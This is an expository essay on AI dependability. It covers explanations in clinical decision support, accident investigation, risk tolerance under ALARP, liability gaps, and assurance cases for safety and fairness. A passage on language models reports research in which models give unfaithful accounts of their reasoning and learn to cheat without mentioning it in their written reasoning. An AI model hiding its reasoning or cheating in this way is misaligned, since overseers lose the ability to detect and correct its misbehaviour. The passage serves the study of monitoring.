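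Knowing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction for it was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula stayed closer to that prediction than those who didn't. Participants who saw a short version of the formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so at least some of them had understood it.

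Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and the harmful effect of the formula didn't appear. In the fourth, it largely disappeared when the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A few lines of ordinary code could produce that warning if someone had thought of the combination beforehand. A hospital could likewise ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's, although this would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

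The newer medical evidence is thin and hasn't changed the conclusions much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap, but the additional increase with the heatmap was not statistically significant. Another found that people understood explanations of the form "the answer would have been different if…" better than the alternatives, and trusted and liked them more. But trust is a poor measure of safety, since an explanation that made people trust wrong answers would score well on it.

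Some experiments are designed in a way that can't show whether explanations contribute to safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, participants do better the more they trust the AI.

Alattal and colleagues report a more favourable result from a pilot study for an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. Clinicians diagnosed more accurately overall when they saw explanations of the model's individual predictions, though the group also worried about over-reliance. The pilot had eight clinicians and ten synthetic patients, and the model misclassified only two of the patients, so the study shows little about how well explanations help people catch errors.

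The expert group's discussion of one error is more informative than the pilot's results. A neural network wrongly classified a patient as at high risk of a heart attack, with 97 percent confidence. LIME attributed the answer to the patient's age, weight and history of heart rhythm problems, kidney disease and stroke, which the group considered clinically valid reasons. No faithful explanation can expose this kind of error, because the model used sensible evidence and the patient was an exception. Explanations can help only when a model errs for bad reasons. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested errors of that kind, and the explanations mostly failed to help the clinicians.

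The clinicians in the expert group also said that LIME's charts would take too long to interpret on a busy ward. A hospital can test whether its staff use such charts by occasionally replacing them with nonsense in a simulation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. If doctors make equally good decisions, with equal confidence, from nonsense explanations and real ones, the real ones aren't helping them.

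People may not notice when an explanation is flawed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a flawed explanation of a correct answer seldom made participants doubt the answer immediately. Most tried to make sense of the explanation instead. Participants were more likely to question the AI when a visual and a written explanation contradicted each other, which suggests that a visible disagreement between explanations warns people better than a single explanation does.

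If engineers count a doctor with a heatmap as a safeguard in their safety claim, they need to measure how often the doctor overrides the model's wrong advice, because the doctor and the model may find the same cases difficult. Without that measurement, the heatmap could mainly make it easier to blame the doctor.

### Explaining an accident

Investigators have more time than operators, so an explanation that takes a day to read can still be useful to them. Their main difficulty is getting the right records. In Tempe, the log contained each classification, but an investigator would also have needed the sensor data and the exact version of the classifier to explain why the software took the woman for a vehicle. LIME's randomness is a problem here too, because two experts could run it on the same case and give a court different answers. Alattal and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of their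 two example cases to get a consistent result.

An explanation helps an accident investigator by shortening the list of theories to test. An investigator who has the model and the input can often test a theory directly. If a heatmap suggests that a hospital tag caused a wrong diagnosis, the investigator can remove the tag and run the model again. This test is necessary because heatmaps can highlight a tag that the model ignores. The investigator can then check the proposed repair by replaying the accident with the new version, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

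However, an explanation of the model covers only part of an accident. It would not have revealed that Uber had removed the second operator or that the software delayed braking for a second.

### Explanations as safety evidence

Safety engineers have worked out how explanations could fit into a safety case. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli (2022) use the example of a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a ventilator. They conclude that explanations can provide valuable evidence but can't assure safety by themselves. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, Ward and Habli (2020) offer a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough. Developers who use it must justify their choice of explanation method and format for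 a particular time, setting and audience, so they can't just claim that a model is "explainable" in general.

The argument for using explanations as evidence is that engineers have no exact specification to check a model against. For example, nobody can write down exactly which combinations of age, blood pressure and medical history should count as a high risk of heart attack. Alattal and colleagues describe explanations as a way to validate the model directly, by showing that its predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and agree with medical knowledge. The regulators in their group wanted to compare these variables across several models before choosing one. Of the three models, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, relied most on age, while the other two relied most on a history of angina.

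The comparison also showed that the hospital might not need to explain a neural network, because the other two models were better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the neural network scored 0.80, logistic regression (the simplest of the three) scored 0.90, and the random forest scored 0.96. For this kind of data, choosing a model that people can read directly may be easier than explaining one they can't. That option is less realistic for X-rays or free text.

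Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to build explanations into the existing procedures of Britain's National Health Service. NHS standards already require a hazard log, which records hazards and the measures against them, and a clinical safety case. But they were written for conventional software and don't specify what evidence an AI system should provide about its reasoning. Gigiu would add explanations at five points:

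1. During hazard identification, a summary of the features the model relies on goes into the hazard log.
2. During verification, explanations of individual cases show whether the model's reasons match clinical expectations.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case brings these findings together and links them to the remaining risks.
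5. After release, the hospital monitors whether the explanations change over time.

The proposal is practical because it adds no new documents, but it comes from a conceptual paper by one independent researcher, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm. The second point looks the weakest. A model's explanation can make clinical sense even when its output is wrong, as the expert group's case showed, and a heatmap can misrepresent what the model uses. The fifth point is more promising, because a change in the explanations can prompt the hospital to retest the model even if each explanation is imperfect.

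Explanations do not replace a measured failure rate. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning, alongside others such as probabilistic assessment, robustness and verifiability. The report comes from a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF.

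Some hospital teams have given explanations lower priority. Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system, estimates the risk of sepsis for patients in an American emergency department. A nurse watches the results on a tablet and phones the doctor responsible for any patient at high risk. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped to develop and evaluate the system, report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020) that they gave priority to thorough documentation and to testing it on the hospital's own patients. They argue that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Doctors can do this because they know how often the tests are wrong and because regulators check them. The comparison supports using an unexplained model only where someone has measured its error rates equally well. Sendak and colleagues also gave explanations lower priority because experts disagree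 about what counts as sepsis, so it was unclear what a correct explanation would look like.

### Inside the model, and in its own words

Researchers have two newer sources of explanations for language models. One is the model's internal activity, which they try to trace from question to answer. The other is the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a simple sum with the computation traced inside the model. The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the result while the other worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave a clear and plausible but wrong explanation, describing the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying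 the 1. The tracing method was also limited, giving the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Written reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. At that rate, an auditor who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model had used a hint should lower that estimate only to about 8 percent after finding no mention of one. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, and their rates may be quite different, but a company that wants to rely on written reasoning would need to measure the rate for its own model.

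Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it can learn to cheat without writing about it.

By 2026, investigators were using transcripts to study the behavior of AI agents. Wijk and colleagues, for example, used them to examine what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face and why. A transcript in which an agent plans a break-in is strong evidence of a problem. But a safety case mostly needs evidence that there is no problem, and a transcript without such a plan is only weak evidence of that.

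Engineers might still be able to defend a modest claim about how reliably a safeguard detects misbehaviour. If the safeguard is a program that reads the model's reasoning, they could plant many examples of misbehaviour and measure how many the program misses. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to misbehaviour like the planted examples, and they would have to repeat the test after further training. Claiming that a model has no dangerous intentions because nobody has found any inside it would require a much more complete method than the one that could account for a quarter of the prompts.

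### The right to an answer

People can be entitled to an explanation even if it makes nobody safer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues quote the EU's data protection regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan needs to know why in order to contest the decision.

An explanation can help people contest a wrong decision even if it leaves out most of how the model works. Suppose a city tells a family that it stopped their payments because they hadn't answered a letter of 3 March. The family can then show that the letter went to their old address. A heatmap or a list of 22 weighted features would be less useful to them than a specific reason they can challenge. The city could measure the quality of its explanations by how many families whose payments were wrongly stopped get them back.

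Explanations can also tell people what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. Alattal and colleagues' experts pointed out that some of the suggested changes, such as a lower age, are impossible. Those are useless as advice, but a rejected applicant may still want to know that age counted against them so they can challenge its use.

Faithfulness matters at least as much here as it does for safety. If the model had given the family a high score because of their neighbourhood, but the city told them only about the letter, they could win the argument about the letter and still get another high score the next month.

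## Who bears the risk and who decides what is acceptable

A family that wins its appeal corrects one decision, but somebody still has to decide how many such mistakes the city may make and which families may suffer them. The dependability taxonomy doesn't set that limit, so engineers have to get it elsewhere. They can learn from ethics researchers, who have studied what makes such a limit fair. Safety regulators have already faced some of the same questions, and their answers are a good place to start.

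### How engineers set a tolerable risk

The most familiar way to define acceptable risk is a numerical target, such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Measurements can show whether an aircraft meets the target, but not whether the target is right. Whoever set it had to judge how much safety is worth paying for and which events count as catastrophic.

Another method is to compare a new system with what people already use. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "overall at least as good", requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rests on the value judgement that today's risk is a fair starting point. Developers of the most capable AI models often make a similar comparison, asking how much risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk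 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If each model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release looked alarming.

In Britain, anyone whose work creates a risk must keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The standard account is *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. HSE gives these figures as guidelines for the risk of death.

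| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

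The word "grossly" is meant to favour safety. Suppose a new £5 million barrier would prevent one death over its lifetime, and the regulator values that at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the barrier. But if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator has to build it. Both the £2 million figure and the factor of three are value judgements.

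HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones, because society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse. It also admits that each of its three criteria has a flaw. A fixed limit for everyone can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out objections that aren't about costs. Requiring the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. HSE combines the three in its framework in the hope that each will make up for the others' flaws. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

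### What an average hides

A risk limit also has to specify whom it applies to, because the average risk can meet the limit while the risk to a small group is far above it. Suppose people who claim benefits online have to pass an automatic identity check, which wrongly locks out 1 person in 10,000. People over 80 make up 5 percent of users, and everyone uses the check equally often.

| Users | Checks | Wrongly locked out | Failure rate |
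|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 100,000 | 105 | 0.00105 |
| Everyone else | 1,900,000 | 95 | 0.00005 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 200 | 0.0001 |

The failure rate for people over 80 is 21 times the rate for everyone else. They make up 5% of users but experience more than half of the failures.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. By the rule for clean test runs, about 30,000 random cases without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Only about 1,500 of those cases would involve people over 80, so for them the same run gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. At the older group's rate in the table, those 1,500 cases would produce no failures about one time in five.

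The tester needs about 30,000 cases from the older group to give them the same assurance as users overall. A random sample would need 600,000 cases to include that many, 20 times the original number. Deliberately recruiting 30,000 cases from people over 80 is much cheaper. At their actual failure rate, the check would lock out the user in more than 30 of those cases, and the problem would be obvious.

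That works only if the tester suspects that age matters. It also depends on recording failures correctly for each group. The developers of the health-care algorithm could not do this because they had used cost in place of illness.

Comparing totals can even favour a change that makes the disparity worse. Suppose a new version raises failures among people over 80 from 105 to 155 but cuts them among everyone else from 95 to 10. The total falls from 200 to 165, so the new version is "overall at least as good", even though failures among the older users have risen by almost half.

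Safety regulators know that an average can hide people who face a much higher risk. In the late 1990s, the risk of dying from a gas accident in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, in more danger. HSE says that concern about such cases overrides the average, and it responded with enforcement and publicity. Engineers often calculate the risk to a hypothetical person with a given exposure, such as someone who lives next to a chemical plant, instead of averaging over the whole country. Ethics researchers also look for groups whose exposure depends on age, race, language or income as well as on where they live.

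### Benefit, consent and appeal

Even if everyone faced the same risk, the arrangement could still be unfair. The woman who died in Tempe bore the risk of Uber's test programme, but she was neither a customer nor an employee, and nobody had asked her whether she accepted it. The British limits make some allowance for this, since the limit for members of the public is ten times as strict as the limit for workers. Workers are paid for taking the risk and can, in principle, look for another job.

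Consent is harder to obtain for an AI system than for surgery, which a patient can refuse. Pedestrians can't refuse to share the road with automated cars. The families in the invented city could refuse a fraud score only by giving up their housing benefit, so a signature on the application form would be very weak evidence of consent. For risks like these, the nearest substitute for individual consent is a public decision that the people affected can influence.

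HSE based its limit for industrial disasters on a judgement by ministers. Reports on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, went to Parliament, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE now proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit therefore has a democratic origin, although the residents did not make the judgement themselves.

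HSE's numerical limits cover only deaths, and even deaths are hard to compare. HSE notes that there is no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or to weight a death from a particularly dreaded cause such as cancer. Harms such as exclusion, surveillance and loss of dignity are even harder to compare. Suppose the city could halve the number of wrongly stopped payments by reading every family's bank transactions. The failure rate would fall, but the city would be surveilling thousands of families who were never at risk of losing their payments. If some of them stopped applying, the failure rate might fall further, because people who don't apply can't have their payments stopped.

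AI companies' own limits are not much help here. Most are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues consider them poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Some researchers have also proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but others doubt that such harms can be described well in the terms of risk management.

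When a city can't agree in advance on a fair limit, it can at least let people challenge the result. An appeal lets a family object to a harm that the engineers didn't list. For the appeal to work, an official needs the power to overturn the decision, and the family needs enough money to get by while it waits.

### Specification, responsibility and liability

Somebody also has to answer such a challenge. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains why there may be nobody to do so when a machine makes the decision. The team, which included engineers, a lawyer and a philosopher, describes three gaps.

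The semantic gap is the difference between what designers want a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, an automated car should not cross a solid line in the road, but a human driver would cross it to get around an obstacle. A car that always followed the rule could cause a rear-end collision. "Acceptable safety" has no definite meaning in that situation until the designers decide what the car should do.

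The responsibility gap arises because people deserve blame only for what they could control and could reasonably have known about. If a learned system behaves harmfully in a way nobody intended or foresaw, its makers and users may have caused the harm without deserving blame for it.

The liability gap leaves the victim to bear the loss. Under English law, an employer generally has to compensate people whom its employees negligently injure at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A machine isn't a legal person and can't be negligent, so replacing the employee with a machine removes that claim. The victim can sue the manufacturer instead, but may have to prove that the product was already defective when it was sold, which is difficult if it has since learned or changed.

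Burton and colleagues illustrate a narrower version of this gap with AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A patient can claim compensation if a doctor gives such advice negligently, but nobody has been negligent if the system gives the same advice and the doctor reasonably relies on it.

This creates a bad incentive. Suppose a company's couriers negligently cause injuries worth £400,000 a year, and the company pays for all of them. It replaces the couriers with pavement robots that cause injuries worth £600,000 a year, but victims can prove the company was at fault for only a quarter of that amount. The company now pays £150,000 a year, which is £250,000 less than before, even though its deliveries cause more harm. The victims bear the other £450,000.

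Burton and colleagues propose making whoever uses such a machine liable for it as an employer is liable for an employee. The law would then be "tech neutral", neither encouraging nor discouraging a switch from people to machines that are equally safe. A 2018 British law does something similar for automated cars by making insurers liable, but it doesn't cover other machines. The employer-style liability seems the most useful of the paper's proposals, because it protects victims without anyone having to find out why the machine failed.

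For the other two gaps, the paper recommends reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy. A design team would make judgements about difficult cases, compare them with its principles and with what is technically possible, and revise each until they fit together. This would force the team to decide about the solid line before the car meets an obstacle, and the team could then fairly answer for the result. But the paper gives this job to "competent moral judges" with technical understanding and nothing to gain personally, and such a panel could easily leave out the people the car would hit. The paper does call for representatives of as many affected groups as possible, but later, when somebody has to accept the finished safety argument and changing the design is expensive.

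The responsibility gap may also be smaller than it looks. Burton and colleagues say that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and much of what goes wrong is foreseeable. Uber didn't intend its software to overlook a pedestrian, but the company knew that people jaywalk and chose to remove the second operator. Managers who couldn't have predicted a machine's specific mistake can still be responsible for deploying it without a safeguard.

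The paper deals mainly with physical injury, though it acknowledges that autonomous systems carry other risks. The technical problem it describes persists. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still describe gaps that engineers must close before autonomous systems can match the integrity of conventional ones, and they hope only that their extensions to existing methods will go some way towards closing them.

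### Claims that nobody can test

An engineer may accept all of this and still object that "the system respects human dignity" protects nobody if no observation could show it to be false. A company could repeat that claim after any scandal. "No more than 1 in 10,000 eligible families loses its benefit, in any language group" is a narrower promise, but an auditor can check whether the city has kept it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that setting limits in advance also makes it harder to rationalize a risk as acceptable afterwards.

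The ethicists answer that measuring a harm can narrow its definition until it leaves out the original complaint. If the city measured dignity by how quickly it answers letters, it could reach its target while its letters still treated every family as a suspect. An official could then point to the target whenever someone complained. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on public participation in cities' use of AI, warns that when officials treat numbers as neutral facts, the numbers can replace argument. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* is the organisers' account of an expert meeting that the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held during the Paris summit. It reports that the experts considered thresholds useful when someone can check whether a system meets them, but also full of value judgements that a precise probability can hide.

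Both sides are right, and the conflict is partly avoidable. The city can't measure dignity very well, but it can promise that a person will read every appeal, that families will keep their payments while they wait, and that nobody will have to prove their innocence without seeing the evidence. An auditor can test all of those promises. Because the promises don't cover everything dignity means, the city also needs a way for families to say when a promise fails to address what matters to them.

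### Choosing the limits for AI

Participation in these decisions is recent in AI. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* asked members of the public about AI development, and OpenAI responded to the exercise. People cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. At the Seoul summit the following year, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. That phrase doesn't specify who must trust these actors, and a company could satisfy it without asking anyone who bears the risk.

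The experts who answered *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. They worried about conflicts of interest, since a company might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below the limit. They didn't agree on how to justify any particular threshold. About 70 percent of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, so the survey can't show what the wider public would want, although a public consultation ran alongside it.

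What counts as intolerable can depend on where the decision-maker lives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that damage to infrastructure might be affordable for a rich country but catastrophic elsewhere. A company that sets one limit for the whole world is therefore deciding for people whose losses it may badly misjudge.

Practice seems to lag behind these recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) awards points to companies that consult the public or regulators about tolerable risk, and at least one company scored zero. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of trying to set society's risk tolerance themselves instead of leaving it to democratic deliberation. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks already call for participation, but that methods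 for involving affected people remain limited or underused, and that it is unclear how to turn their input into decisions.

That last step looks possible for a single, well-defined system. Suppose the city could raise the fraud score that triggers an investigation from 80 to 90. An engineer might estimate that this would spare 40 eligible families an investigation each month and let £30,000 of fraud through. Those figures don't determine which threshold is right, but a panel of benefit recipients and other taxpayers could discuss the choice without knowing how the model works. If the panel's decision is binding, the engineer has a requirement to test. Assembling a panel would be much harder for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, because almost everyone is affected and few of the risks have reliable estimates.

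*The urban right to AI* warns that such panels may be captured by organised interests, exclude the same people as before, or be merely symbolic. Its remedies include fixed terms, rules on conflicts of interest, and records that preserve disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. In the city, the record might show that the panel chose 80 by seven votes to five, and that all five members who had once lost their own payments wanted 90.

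## Assurance cases for safety and ethical claims

The panel's vote sets a limit for the city, which must then show that it stays within that limit. Someone has to bring together the test results, the staffing rules and the reasons for believing them in a form an outsider can check. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, and several groups now want to use the same format for claims about fairness and other ethical principles.

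A hypothetical triage tool for a hospital emergency department shows how an assurance case works. A nurse enters each arriving patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. The tool then marks the patient as urgent or able to wait, but the nurse can overrule it.

### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim is what the hospital wants other people to accept, in this example that the tool is acceptably safe and fair. The context defines where the claim applies: version 3 of the software, adult patients, and one department with at least two triage nurses on duty. The hospital needs a new case if it starts using the tool for children.

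An assurance case divides its top claim into subclaims until each is specific enough to test. Evidence supports the lowest subclaims, and each argument step gives the reason why the subclaims below a claim, if true, are enough to establish it. The table shows the safety branch for the triage tool.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool and the nurse together wrongly leave no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients waiting |
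| Subclaim about the tool | It misses no more than 2 percent of urgent patients |
| Evidence | It missed 150 of 10,000 urgent patients in the hospital's records |
| Subclaim about the nurses | They correct at least 96 percent of those misses |
| Evidence | In a simulation with 1,000 of the tool's past mistakes, they corrected 975 |
| Argument step | 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, which is below 1 in 1,000 |

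Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s, has different symbols for claims, argument steps, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications.

The argument linking a claim to its evidence is easy to leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a template for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is supported directly by evidence. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why the developer's tests would rule out an attack the testers hadn't thought of.

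A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. Suppose the simulation took place on quiet weekday mornings, and on a crowded Saturday night the nurses would correct only 80 percent of the tool's mistakes. The tool and the nurse would then leave 0.02 × 0.2, or 4 in 1,000, urgent patients waiting. That is four times the limit, even though all the evidence in the table would still be accurate.

The hospital could answer this doubt by repeating the simulation on busy nights. It could also add a third nurse when the waiting room is full, or restrict the claim to quiet shifts and stop using the tool on busy ones.

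### Where the fairness branch needs a decision

The claim in the fairness branch is that the tool doesn't put women or men at an unfair disadvantage. Half of the 10,000 urgent patients in the records were women, and the tool missed 100 of the women and 50 of the men. The developers can change these numbers by adjusting the score at which the tool marks a patient as urgent.

| Score that counts as urgent | Urgent women missed | Urgent men missed | Non-urgent patients marked urgent |
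|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 100 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 2,000 of 40,000 |
| Lower for women | 50 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 40,000 |
| Higher for men | 100 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 1,500 of 40,000 |

If fairness means treating the same score in the same way, only the first setting is fair. If it means missing the same share of urgent women and men, only the other two are fair, although raising the cut-off for men harms men without helping any woman. Lowering the cut-off for women catches 50 more urgent women but also puts 1,000 more non-urgent patients in the urgent queue, which would weaken the safety branch by keeping the nurses busier.

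More data would make the numbers in the table more precise, but it could not show which setting is fair. Somebody has to decide what fairness requires here and how much extra waiting is acceptable to achieve it.

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had evidence, but they were using different measures of fairness. An assurance case would have had to state the company's reasons for choosing its measure, which are still not public.

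The safety branch also contains a judgement, because somebody chose the limit of 1 in 1,000. But most people would agree on counting urgent patients who are left to wait, whereas they disagree about what to count in the fairness branch. Once the hospital has chosen a measure and a limit, evidence can show whether the tool stays within that limit.

The case should therefore record who made the choice and why. Kaas and colleagues accept minutes or transcripts of meetings as evidence that an appropriately diverse team designed a tool. Minutes could also show that patients helped choose the score, but not that the group chose well.

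### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have revised the method to make weak reasoning harder to hide, and they call the result Assurance 2.0. It allows five kinds of argument step, and the triage case uses all of them:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, as when "acceptably safe" becomes "no more than 1 in 1,000".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as results for women and for men.
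- **Substitution** lets one thing stand for another, as when past records stand for future patients.
- **Calculation** combines numbers, such as the error rates of the tool and the nurses.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a measurement to the claim it supports.

Reviewers have different reasons to doubt each kind of step. They can check a calculation in a minute, but a substitution may take months to justify, because the records could come from a milder winter or an older version of the tool. Many claims about AI depend on this kind of substitution, using benchmark results in place of evidence from real use.

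Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that separates a true claim from a false one. A survey in which the nurses say they like the tool is weak evidence of safety, since they might like it just as much if it were dangerous. The simulation is stronger evidence, because nurses who usually follow the tool's bad advice would be very unlikely to correct 975 mistakes out of 1,000.

Finally, those who write an assurance case must look for defeaters, record how they answered each one and list the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that the writers have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and meeting it still depends on the writers' judgement of what is credible. Writers at a hospital that had never run short of nurses, for example, might not consider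 a shortage on a Saturday night.

### Proposals for ethical claims

Christopher Burr and David Leslie extended assurance cases from safety to ethics in *Ethical Assurance*. They thought that audits and documentation are useful but tend to come too late to change a system's design. In their version, the project team builds the case throughout the project, with goals such as fairness, sustainability or explainability, and involves the people the system will affect. Burr and Leslie warn that without these people's participation, the case would lack moral legitimacy and could become "ethics washing".

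The principles-based pattern by Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas instead starts with four fixed principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Justice comes at the top. The pattern's main claim is that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). One subclaim rules out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears a system's risk but gets no benefit from it.

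Kaas and colleagues examine fairness across 12 stages, from planning a project to updating or retiring the system. They object to judging fairness only by statistics, partly because companies can game them. For example, an employer with a biased hiring model could program it to select one woman for every man and leave the bias in place. In healthcare, they also consider people other than patients, such as doctors who might lose their skills by relying on a diagnostic tool.

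The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument puts the principles-based pattern above an argument about the safety of the whole system, with arguments about individual AI models below that. Of these proposals, it goes furthest in connecting ethics to engineering, because a claim about who bears the risk has to lead to testable requirements.

| Proposal | Starting point | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
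| *Ethical Assurance* | Goals that the project team and affected people work out | An illustrative example |
| Pattern by Porter and colleagues | Four ethical principles, with justice at the top | A hypothetical robotaxi service |
| Kaas and colleagues | Fairness at every stage of a project | A tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with diabetes |
| Habli and colleagues | The four principles, linked to system and model safety | Parts of several systems, including a robot that helps people dress |

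These trials produced templates, lists of claims to consider and worked examples. They show that people can write such cases, but not that writing one would lead a hospital to treat its patients more fairly. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* quotes one of the BIG argument's developers as saying that the argument draws on real projects in healthcare, aviation and the car industry. That is a good reason to expect the method to be practical, though the projects didn't test it.

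The example in *Fair by design* shows what a fairness case could add to an accuracy test. The developers of the diabetes tool selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records for training and testing. They used the 20 most frequently recorded measurements, such as blood counts and body mass index. A reviewer could ask whether people who rarely see a doctor were more likely to have their records left out. If they were, the tool could score well on the selected records and still serve those people badly.

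Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between hazards and requirements with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95 percent of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest. Another is that a false alarm sends firefighters to the wrong place, so the system may raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. The justice argument also covers who lives near the missed fires, since the satellite could meet its requirement while missing most of the fires in one poor district.

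*E-LENS* instead uses STPA to derive ethical claims. It starts with what users require and derives the claims from the ways a system could violate those requirements. It applies this method to a system that shortlists job applicants. Each claim is easy to trace to its origin, but the method can overlook people who aren't users, such as the applicants if the "user" is the employer.

### Safety cases for the most capable models

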